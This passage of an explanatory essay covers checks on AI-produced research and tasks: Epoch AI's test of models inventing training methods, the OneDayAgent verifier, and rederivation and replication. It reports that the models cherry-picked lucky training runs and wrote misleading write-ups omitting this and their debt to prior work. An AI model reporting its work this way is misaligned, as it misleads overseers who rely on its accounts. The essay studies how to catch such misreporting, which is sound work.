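This evidence comes from only two research questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But a repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same failures. The reviewing subagent rejected two bad papers, but without a good paper for comparison, nobody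 can tell whether it recognises quality or rejects everything.

### Write-ups that were not directly untrue

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), reported by Epoch AI in October 2026, describes a related test. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a model. The goal was to match the improvement from a recent human method that neither had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of that gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

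Fable 5 and Sol both overstated what they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones with lucky scores. Fable 5's notes describe the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described their methods in detail without making clear how little the methods helped or how much they owed to earlier work. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue".

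Choosing the best of several runs can make a useless change look like progress. If ten runs differ only by chance, the best will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. A checker that compared the reported score with the record of that run would find that they matched.

A gate with access to the full experiment log would have caught this. A program can count the runs and reject any claim of improvement that doesn't account for all of them. The system should then repeat the experiment a number of times fixed in advance and report the average. For claims of novelty, a checker should compare the write-up with the agent's notes and code as well as with the literature, because the models' reasoning showed that they had drawn on existing methods.

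Newer models did better on the task but still needed such a check. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a method based partly on the human one, which it had probably seen in training, but it didn't mention this in its write-up. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on a different test made up of real work from the organization.

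### Checking the whole result

The simplest check of a whole result is to compare it with the original request. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into a system for everyday tasks such as preparing a report or editing a presentation. The system splits a request into up to six subtasks, carries them out and assembles the result. A verifier then compares the result with the user's original words, the answers to the subtasks and the attached files. If something is missing or inconsistent, the system repairs that part and checks again. In one case, the agent had gathered text and pictures for a presentation but failed to produce the file. The verifier detected this, and the system created the file.

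The researchers tested four versions of the system on 104 tasks, with a score of 1 for perfect work.

| Version | Average score | Average time | Perfect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither splitting nor final check | 0.771 | 27.6 minutes | 52 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 minutes | 54 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 minutes | 51 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 minutes | 58 |

The final check seems well worth the roughly two extra minutes it takes, but some of its gain may be luck. The version with only a final check repaired about four results, yet seven fewer tasks scored zero. At least three of those improvements must have had another cause, such as ordinary variation between runs.

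The verifier was also lenient. In the full system, it passed 95 results at the first attempt, but only 58 were perfect, so at least 37 of those it passed had lost points. It sent nine for repair, and six recovered. Comparing a result with the request is a good way to find missing parts and drift, but it doesn't show whether a complete and relevant answer is true.

Independent rederivation tests that more directly. A second person or system gets the original question and sources, but none of the first system's intermediate claims, and works out an answer. The scientists who evaluated Kosmos did this for single statements, and a designer can do it for a whole conclusion. Someone who starts again from the city's question might think of the depot's grid connection and read about all eight cities.

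Suppose two analyses of a yes-or-no question are each right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli found among nine language models, it is right 87 percent of the time. Deriving a conclusion a second time can take as much work as the original task, so it makes most sense when the conclusion will lead to an expensive or irreversible decision.

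Both analyses will still be wrong if they rely on the same faulty data. Replication avoids this by collecting new data. For the training methods in Epoch AI's test, that means new runs, and for the detector it would mean data with real-world changes instead of ones the agent designed. The city could run two electric buses on its hilliest route for a winter before ordering 40. That would show whether the savings from the summer trial hold up in harder conditions. It would not reveal that the depot's connection can't charge 40 buses, because charging two is well within its capacity.
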